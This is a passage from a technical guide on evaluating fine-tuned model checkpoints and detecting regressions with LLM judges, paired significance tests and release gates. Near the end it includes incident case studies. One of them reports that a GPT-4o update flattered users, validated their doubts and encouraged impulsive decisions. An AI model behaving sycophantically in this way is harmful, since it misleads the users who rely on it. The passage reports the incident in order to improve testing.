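Averaging needs the fewest judge calls because the judge grades each checkpoint on its own, but the developer has to decide whether to average the scores or the pass/fail results. Suppose one of the furniture shop's checkpoints never asks for a photo but gets everything else right. Each of its replies scores 0.8 on the rubric and passes, so its average score is 0.8 and its pass rate is 100%. Another checkpoint writes perfect replies to 80% of the prompts but leaves out the 30-day limit in the rest, which score 0.7 and fail. Its average score is 0.94, but its pass rate is only 80%.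 The shop should choose between the two measures before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that favours the checkpoint it already prefers.

Measuring each checkpoint's win rate against a baseline model takes two judgments per prompt, one for each order of the replies, so the total number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

Ratings allow a developer to compare only some of the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model gives each model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

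$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

The developer fits the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If checkpoint A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to one in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to one for A against C, so A should win about 69% of the time. This only works if one number per model can account for the verdicts. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

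### Grading outputs and ordering models

A judge can be good at grading single outputs and bad at ranking models, or the reverse.

Random errors turn some good replies into failures and some bad replies into passes, so they partly cancel in an average. A judge that gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong, like the one in the previous section, shrinks a ten-point gap between two checkpoints to six points but doesn't change their order. The shop needs about three times as many prompts to detect the smaller gap.

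Suppose checkpoint A gives good replies 78% of the time and checkpoint B 80%. A much better judge errs only by passing a quarter of A's bad replies because they are neatly laid out. It therefore scores A at 83.5% and B at 80%. This judge is wrong about fewer than 3% of the checkpoints' combined replies, yet it ranks the worse checkpoint first. Using more prompts would only make the shop more confident in the wrong choice.

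*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail verdicts and unlimited data, a judge ranks models in their true order if it beats chance and has the same error rates for every model. It also proves that these conditions are not enough on a scale with three or more levels. For example, suppose a judge rates replies as 1 (bad), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good), and its only error is to give 80% of adequate replies a 1. A model whose replies are all adequate has a true average of 2.0, but the judge gives it 1.2. A model with 60% bad and 40% good replies has a true average of 1.8, and the judge gives it 1.8. The judge ranks the worse model higher even though its error rates are the same for both. This is a good reason to prefer pass-or-fail verdicts for ranking, though the problem doesn't always arise. When Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about judge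 quality, the rankings held up on some benchmarks, such as GPQA, but not on others, such as Omni-MATH.

### Swapping the judge

A developer without human labels might check a ranking by repeating it with another judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how far this check can be trusted. It used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote, covering nine models and 33 model pairs. Five judges evaluated every comparison in both orders. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but they dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

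They measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Nine models make 36 pairs, so each reversed pair costs about 0.056. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes had a statistically significant winner. It shows how often the judge also found a significant winner, and how often it was the same one.

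| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Correct winners, of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

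Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.667. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the models almost as the voters did, as one would expect if most of their disagreements cancel out. Luna's disagreements did not cancel out. It scored Anthropic's models about 25 points higher than the voters did (a win counts as 100 and a tie as 50), and the voters had put those models in the last three places. With only nine models, every judge's tau was within the range that random errors would produce, so the rankings alone could not show that the errors were systematic, but the scores broken down by provider did.

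More verdicts helped only the judges that already agreed with the voters. On 22 of 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the voters' winner reliably, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. At every sample size tested, up to 100, Luna failed to identify the winner reliably on 16 pairs and Opus on eight.

Agreement between judges from different providers was a limited safeguard. When Luna and Haiku both found the same significant winner, they were right in seven of eight cases, but that left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were both wrong on one. Without human votes, a developer can't tell which of these situations they are in. I would trust a small set of human labels more than a second judge, and Han and Kim take much the same view.

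The study ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, so Luna's result may be a poor guide to its best performance. The votes measure what visitors to a website preferred, and the larger Claude judges may have disagreed with the votes because they gave more weight to correctness than the visitors did. Han and Kim raise this possibility but did not test it.

Majority voting did no better than the best single judges, possibly because the judges tended to disagree with the voters on the same comparisons. The three cheapest judges all opposed the human vote in 15.8% of the cases where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Some of those human votes were probably odd choices by individual visitors, so shared judge errors don't explain all of the overlap.

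A more careful way to pool judges is to estimate how reliable each one is. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a factor $\gamma_k$ for judge $k$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero picks winners almost at random, and its verdicts have little influence on the ratings. In simulations with judges of unequal reliability, the ordinary model's confidence intervals kept shrinking around biased ratings as data was added, making it "more confidently wrong". The new model's intervals contained the true ratings about as often as they should. But $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking fitted to all the judges, and that ranking may be wrong. Three of Han and Kim's five judges favoured Anthropic's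 models more than the voters did, so weighting by agreement could well have favoured those three judges.

### Choosing the baseline model

The choice of baseline model can change a ranking about as much as the choice of judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. They then used each model in turn as the baseline and checked the resulting ranking against the full set of comparisons and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

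The middling models made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline gave a tau of 0.957 with the full ranking. o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline, with a tau of 0.818.

Suppose a team compares each of two checkpoints with a baseline model. A prompt helps separate the checkpoints only if the judge returns different verdicts for them. If both lose to the baseline, the prompt doesn't show which is better. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When o3 was the baseline, only 45% of prompts on average separated a given pair of models, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

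Most benchmarks are too small for close comparisons. Suppose one checkpoint does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. To detect this 80% of the time with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs 617 such prompts, or about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3.

Replacing the worst baseline with the best raised the tau correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best, using all pairs, raised it by 0.18. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the baseline's importance because there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger set are usually further apart. Even so, developers usually spend far more effort choosing the judge than the baseline.

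Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against an outside baseline for three or fewer models, since judging every pair takes no more comparisons. They recommend using a natural opponent if there is one, which for the shop's release decision is the deployed model. But if all eight checkpoints beat the deployed model on nearly every prompt, a checkpoint from the middle of the run would probably be a better baseline for ranking them. A quick trial can identify bad baselines. In the study, ten prompts were enough to place the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

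### The same models on different tasks

Even an accurate ranking applies only to the kind of tasks that produced it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. It also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the staff standard.

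In an earlier round, in October, the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few unusual results could move a model's average by several points. I doubt that chance explains all of the 17-point gap, but I wouldn't take its exact size too seriously.

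A single index can also hide the fact that the lower-scoring model is better at some tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A developer choosing a model to fine-tune for refund messages should therefore test the candidates on refund messages, even if one of them scores higher on a public index.

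### Choosing a rewriter's training settings

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used judges to make this kind of choice in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, which studied the effects of training models on a mixture of web pages and rewritten versions of those pages. For part of the study, they built rewriters in four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 4,000 rewrites by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. They had to choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

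They proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned each rewriter with several combinations of settings, which gave between six and 12 candidate checkpoints per size. For the 1-billion size, they shortlisted seven of 31 runs.
2. Every checkpoint rewrote the same 100 web pages in four styles: a maths explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table and a tutorial. This produced 400 rewrites per checkpoint.
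3. An existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, supplied a reference rewrite for each page and style.
4. Two judges, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, received the page, the instruction and two rewrites. Each returned +1, −1 or 0 for a tie, in both orders. Some comparisons were between a checkpoint and SmolLM2, and others between two checkpoints.
5. For each judge, the researchers computed Elo ratings and converted them into an expected win rate against SmolLM2. A checkpoint's final score was the average of its two win rates.

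| Rewriter size | Chosen learning rate and epochs | Win rate | Best rejected checkpoint | Worst checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550M | 0.0001, 15 | 28.3% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| 837M | 0.0002, 10 | 32.5% | 31.5% | 20.9% |
| 1B | 0.0001, 15 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| 3B | 0.00005, 15 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 33.9% |

The judges were useful for ruling out bad settings. At both smaller sizes, the two checkpoints with the lowest learning rate came last. The judges were much less useful for choosing among the good settings, where the leading scores were at most a point apart. At 1B, the researchers used the checkpoint with the second-highest score, whose confidence interval overlapped the leader's. I don't think they lost any measurable quality by doing so.

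It's less clear that the judges were measuring the right thing. A rewriter is meant to produce text that trains a good model, and the rewrites that read well may not be the best for training. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text from different rewriters. When all the training data was rewritten, the 3B rewriter's text gave a clearly lower loss than the 550M rewriter's, consistent with the judges' scores. When only 13% was rewritten, the 550M rewriter's text did slightly better, even though its win rate was ten points lower.

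In a further test, the 1B rewriter was trained with SFT followed by DPO, without the judges. Its rewrites led to a lower loss in all 15 training runs that used them. This suggests that the training method mattered more than small differences in learning rate. It doesn't show that the judges chose badly, because the new rewriter was also trained differently. Where possible, a developer should run at least a small version of the final task for the two or three leading checkpoints.

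### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the highest score favours checkpoints that were lucky. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and scores each on its own 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 3.54 \text{ points}$$

Some scores will be above 50% and some below, and the developer picks the highest. To work out how high it will be, treat each score's error as a draw from a normal distribution, measured in standard errors. The probability that all $K$ draws fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and its average is

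$$e_K = \int x\,K\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This comes to 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.42 for eight, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The expected inflation is therefore

$$e_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.87 \times 3.54 \approx 6.6 \text{ points}$$

The winner scores about 56.6% on average but would fall back to 50% on new prompts. Adding checkpoints increases this inflation slowly, and quadrupling the prompts halves it.

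Developers normally give every checkpoint the same prompts, which helps. If the list happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this doesn't affect which one is highest. Only the part of the noise that differs between checkpoints can produce a lucky winner. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation becomes

$$e_K\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 6.6-point inflation falls to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.6 and to 3.0 at 0.8. For the shop's eight checkpoints, with 400 shared prompts, a pass rate of 78% and a correlation of 0.6, the inflation is 1.9 points. That would be nearly half of the best checkpoint's four-point lead over the deployed model. The deployed model's score has no such inflation because nobody picked it for being the highest.

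These figures are for checkpoints that are equally good. If some are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of two points, and the noise that differs between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Then about 4/(4 + 1.7), or 70%, of a checkpoint's lead over the average should remain on new prompts.

The shop has to test the winner on fresh prompts to get an unbiased score. Running the judge again on the same 400 would remove some of the randomness in its verdicts, but not the winner's luck in which prompts were on the list. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call this same-item optimism. To measure it, they split a test set in two, choose a checkpoint on one half and compare its apparent gain there with its gain on the other half. The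 shop could similarly choose a winner on 200 prompts and compare it with the deployed model on the other 200.

Testing on new prompts doesn't correct a judge's bias towards one checkpoint's style. If the shop's eight checkpoints were equally good but the judge's bias varied between them with a standard deviation of two points, the checkpoint with the highest score would have about 2.8 points of bias in its favour. That advantage would remain however many new prompts the shop used, so it also needs human labels to detect the bias.

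### How much selection gains

Choosing carefully between checkpoints of one run may gain very little. Chang and colleagues studied 75 supervised fine-tuning runs, mostly on maths, with between ten and 31 checkpoints each. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points, but some of that gap is luck. Eleven equally good checkpoints, scored on the same 500 questions at 50% accuracy and with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, would show a gap of about 3.2 points by chance.

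In the 60 maths runs with complete records, checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on a validation set, and the choices were tested on separate questions. Increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples gained 0.32 points, but the choice gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, choosing with 1,024 validation questions gained 0.09 points over the last checkpoint (−0.06 to 0.22). Choosing by validation loss, a common practice, was worse than keeping the last checkpoint in both sets of runs, by 0.70 and 0.96 points. All of these choices used answer keys or reference answers. A judge adds its own errors, so it would probably do no better on questions like these.

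Checkpoint selection might matter more in reinforcement learning, which is less stable. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained three models of up to about 1 billion parameters with GRPO and saved ten checkpoints per run. Its rule picks the checkpoint with the highest recent training reward on the questions where the model was least confident. After training on school maths problems, the rule's choice beat the last checkpoint on the MATH-500 benchmark by 2.7 points for one model and 0.3 for another, but scored 0.7 points lower for the third. With three runs per model, most of the differences across benchmarks were no larger than the variation between runs.

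For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the last checkpoint is a sensible default, and an earlier one should replace it only if it also wins on fresh prompts. The default is less safe when a judge supplied the reward, because quality can fall late in training while the reward keeps rising.

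## Detecting a regression between two versions of a model

Choosing the best checkpoint doesn't settle whether it should replace the model already in service. A version that is better on average can still fail at things its predecessor did well. Such a loss is called a regression, and developers look for it with a regression test before each release:

1. The developer fixes a list of prompts and keeps it out of the training data.
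2. The old and new versions both answer every prompt, with the same instructions and sampling settings.
3. One unchanged judge grades both sets of replies against the same pass mark. (A change of judge would look like a change in the model, a problem for the next section.)
4. The developer compares the two verdicts on each prompt.
5. A rule written beforehand blocks or allows the release.

Changes to the system around the model are also a reason to run the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, and after any major update to the documents the model draws on.

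### Comparing prompt by prompt

Suppose the furniture shop later retrains its assistant. The old version passes 320 of the 400 test prompts and the new one passes 308.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 290 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 18 | 62 |

The pass rate has fallen three points, from 80% to 77%. An unpaired test treats the two rates as if they came from separate lists of prompts:

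$$z = \frac{0.80 - 0.77}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{400} + \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{400}}} = 1.03$$

But both versions faced the same prompts, and on 352 of them they got the same verdict. Only the other 48 provide evidence about which version is better. If $b$ prompts broke and $c$ were fixed, out of $n$, the paired test is

$$z = \frac{(b-c)/n}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}} = \frac{0.03}{0.0173} = 1.74$$

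If the versions were equally good, the unpaired test would give a z of 1.03 or more about 15% of the time, and the paired test would give a z of 1.74 or more about 4% of the time. The unpaired test found no clear difference, with a 95% interval running from a drop of 8.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The paired interval runs from a drop of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.4, which is fairly good evidence of a regression and a reason to hold the release and look closer, though it isn't proof. The z of 1.74 exceeds the 1.645 needed at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which checks only for drops, but not the 1.96 needed in a two-sided test.

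When a result is this close to the threshold, the choice of formula can decide whether the new version passes. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail data. The test assumes that if nothing has really changed, each of the 48 prompts was as likely to be fixed as to break. Under that assumption, the chance of 30 or more breaking is 5.6%, so the new version narrowly passes. For small test sets, Arawjo prefers the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of exactly 30 breaking. That gives 4.3%, so the new version fails. The release rule therefore has to name the formula.

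Converting a judge's rubric scores to pass or fail discards information. Kübler and colleagues instead randomly swap the old and new scores within each prompt, repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled scores show a drop at least as large as the real one.

All of these tests rely on the judge's verdicts, and the judge's error rates may differ between versions, so someone should read the replies to the 30 broken prompts before concluding that the model got worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each broken prompt a negative flip and divide the number of flips by the number of prompts that the old version got right. For the shop this is 30/320, or 9.4%. They also tried to predict which answers an update would break, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had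 moved. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so there is still no good substitute for running both versions.

### The smallest regression a test can detect

The shop might expect 400 prompts to detect a drop of some fixed size. In fact the size depends on how many prompts change. Prompts that break and prompts that are fixed cancel in the average, but each adds to the uncertainty. If a share $p$ of the prompts changes, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of

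$$\delta = 2.49\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

| Prompts that change | Detectable drop with 400 prompts | Prompts needed to detect a three-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 points | 275 |
| 12% (the shop) | 4.3 points | 825 |
| 20% | 5.6 points | 1,375 |
| 32% | 7.0 points | 2,200 |

If the two versions' results were unrelated, about 32% of verdicts would change at a pass rate of 80%, and pairing would gain nothing. In the shop's case, 12% of verdicts changed, and at that rate the test has only about a 53% chance of detecting a real three-point drop. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe to release.

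A very large test set makes it possible to detect very small drops in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compared models with versions of the same models run at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper but can damage quality. On about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Only 4% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### How much changes when nothing has changed

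Some of the shop's 48 changes would have appeared even if the two versions were identical. To measure this noise floor, the shop can first have the judge grade the old version's replies twice, which shows how inconsistent the judge is. It can then have the old version answer all 400 prompts again and have the judge grade the new replies. Changes in these grades also include the effect of random variation in the model's replies.

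Suppose 12 verdicts change in the first step and 36 in the second. If the shop compared the old version with itself, about 18 prompts would appear to break and 18 would appear to be fixed. Most of the 30 broken prompts could therefore not be real regressions. Before trying to fix them, the shop should draw several fresh replies to each prompt from both versions. It should set the original verdicts aside, because it chose these prompts for their unusual results.

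Judges differ widely in how often their verdicts change when a comparison is repeated. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2% there and 9.7% on AlpacaEval. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard was 4.9%. It gave the same verdict every time on about seven in eight comparisons, but on the rest, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These errors mostly averaged out. No rerun by any judge changed which models beat the baseline, and uncertainty about rankings came mainly from the limited number of prompts.

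Judges are less consistent when the two answers are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI judges to compare 29 pairs of answers, chosen to be well matched, 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair, and on one pair 56% did. It took 11 verdicts for a majority vote to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time. The order of the answers varied between trials, so order bias accounts for some of the inconsistency.

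Other figures on how consistently judges repeat their verdicts are hard to reconcile. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a Qwen 3 judge gave the same rating in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench cases. Norman and colleagues found that single runs of GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark matched its majority verdict 96.5% of the time. Differences in prompts and settings probably explain much of the gap, so a developer should measure the consistency of the judge it uses.

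The tuned model's own noise often matters more. Setting its temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the identical command at temperature zero, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The number of changes is not a reliable sign of a regression by itself. In the same study, one low-precision version of the model changed 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy, and another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points.

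Averaging several replies to each prompt reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a paired comparison into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the choice of replies. With $K$ replies to each prompt,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\mathrm{prompts}} + v_{\mathrm{replies}}/K}{n}}$$

Based on the shop's 36 changes in 400, $v_{\mathrm{replies}}$ is about 0.09, which leaves 0.03 of the total 0.12 for the prompts. With five replies to each prompt, the standard error falls from 1.7 points to 1.1, and a three-point drop would give a z of about 2.7. This takes 4,000 judgments instead of the simple test's 800, but no new prompts.

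Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must be 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging. Wang's data all come from tasks with right and wrong answers, so pairing and averaging may help more or less on tasks scored by a judge model.

### Slices and false alarms

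The overall pass rate can hide a large regression on one type of prompt. Suppose 40 of the shop's 400 prompts concern refunds for damaged goods. Of these, 14 broke and two were fixed, so their pass rate fell from 85% to 55%. On the other 360 prompts, 16 broke and 16 were fixed. The overall three-point drop therefore came entirely from a 30-point drop on a tenth of the prompts. If the new version had made a net gain of 12 passes on the other prompts, the overall pass rate wouldn't have changed.

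An update can raise a model's overall score while making it worse in some subjects. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but in physics it did worse on about three questions for every two on which it improved. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. For the Llama models, Cacioli also tested the usual method of asking each question once. A quarter of the changes it found weren't reliable, and it missed 42% of the reliable ones. But Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is lenient. If both versions have an even chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten will differ by enough to count as a change about half the time.

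Testing every slice creates a new problem. Suppose the shop sorts its prompts into 20 topics and tests each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so the threshold for each topic is 0.25%. The refund slice falls below it, since the chance of 14 or more breaks in 16 changes is 0.21%. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests tend to rise and fall together. In that case, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation, for samples of at least 30.

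Small slices provide little evidence under any correction. In the exact test, a topic needs at least five changed prompts, all of them broken, to fail at 5%, and at least nine to fail at 0.25%. If the 20 topics had 20 prompts each and 12% of prompts changed, a typical topic would have two or three changed prompts and could not fail even if all of them had broken. Exact tests on such small topics also give fewer false alarms than 64%. The shop would do better to name a few slices that matter, such as refunds and safety complaints, and write more prompts for them.

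Alternatively, the shop can retest each failed slice on fresh prompts before concluding that it has regressed. An undamaged slice has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests, so the chance of a false alarm across all 20 slices is again about 5%. The second test can use far more prompts because it covers only the slices that failed the first.

Kübler and colleagues offer a test for damage confined to one task. It computes a z-score for each task and takes the largest, then simulates the case of no damage by tossing a coin for every changed answer and counts how often the largest simulated z-score is at least as high as the observed one. One low-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B passed when they pooled all the tasks (p = 0.21) but failed this test (p = 0.014). Because they tested 17 configurations, that failure could be due to chance. In simulations, pooling was better at finding damage spread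 over many tasks. Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model that fails any of three tests, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

### Test sets that go stale

Developers often add the prompt behind each failure they find to the regression set. Once they fix the failure, both versions usually pass that prompt, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. After a few years, a set can consist mostly of solved problems, with a pass rate near 100% and very little power to detect new failures.

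Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 gave the same result every time. Dropping those questions nearly halved the set but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed in two low-precision versions of the model. This saves money when a developer compares many slight variants of one model. Dropping stable questions is riskier after retraining, which can break behavior that used to be dependable. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Developers should keep the prompts that test any behavior that must not break, however long those prompts have been passing.

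New prompts should come mainly from recent customer messages. Since the test is paired, the shop can replace prompts freely as long as the old version answers the new ones too. It loses only the ability to compare today's pass rate with last year's. If the shop adds 40 prompts because the old version failed them, both versions have to answer those prompts afresh. Some of those failures were bad luck, so reusing the failing replies would make the new version look better than it is.

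### Rules for blocking a release

A common rule blocks the release if the test finds a significant drop. This rewards weak testing, because a test with ten prompts will rarely block anything. A stricter rule allows the release only if the test rules out a drop larger than some limit. Suppose the shop will tolerate a drop of up to five points. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for the drop is 3 + 1.645 × 1.73, or 5.8 points, so the new version fails, and it would have failed under any of the formulas above. Some harmless versions will fail too. With 12% of prompts changing, a version exactly as good as the old one would pass this rule about 89% of the time with 400 prompts, but only about 41% with 100.

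A developer can test the rule by running it on two sets of replies from the old version, which shows how often it blocks an unchanged model, and by planting a known fault to see whether the rule catches it. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) planted faults in a system that handles support tickets, using 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt, an easy fault to detect, cut policy compliance by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the release gate blocked both versions. The gate also blocked both versions with a subtler fault, which changed how the system routed tickets and lowered compliance by eight points in one dataset and two in the other. Two points on 60 tickets is about one ticket, so a gate that sensitive may also block good versions.

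Some faults are easier to catch without a judge. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) studied a system of several cooperating models and found that the best sign of a severe regression was a drop in how well evidence supported the answers. It recommends combining content checks with measurements such as response time and routing.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May.

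According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update's maths, coding, conversation, personality, general usefulness and safety before release. It also gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. These results generally looked good. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it.

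Nobody was measuring the behaviour that got worse, so more prompts or a better significance test would not have helped. The change may even have improved the user trial's results, since people often like agreeable replies. OpenAI also reports that several changes each looked beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem in combination, which is a reason to run the regression test on the final model. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when the user trials look good. Neither account mentions a judge model, so the case isn't evidence for or against using one.

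### Anthropic's undetected bugs

Between August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

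Before deploying changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers try the models, and released to small groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The postmortem doesn't mention a judge model.

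A small test could easily have missed the first fault. At a rate of 0.8%, it would have affected about three replies in a test of 400 prompts on the live servers. Even if all of them had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by less than a percentage point. The fault might also not have appeared in a test at all, because users whose requests went to the wrong server tended to stay there, while others never reached it. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which needs no judge.

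A later case had more to do with the choice of tests. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, telling the model to keep its messages short. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the tool's standing instructions, and gradually releases changes that might make the model less capable.

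## What happens to the record when the judge changes

A regression test compares two versions of a model using the same judge. A developer who charts quality over months needs to keep the same judge throughout, but the judge often changes.

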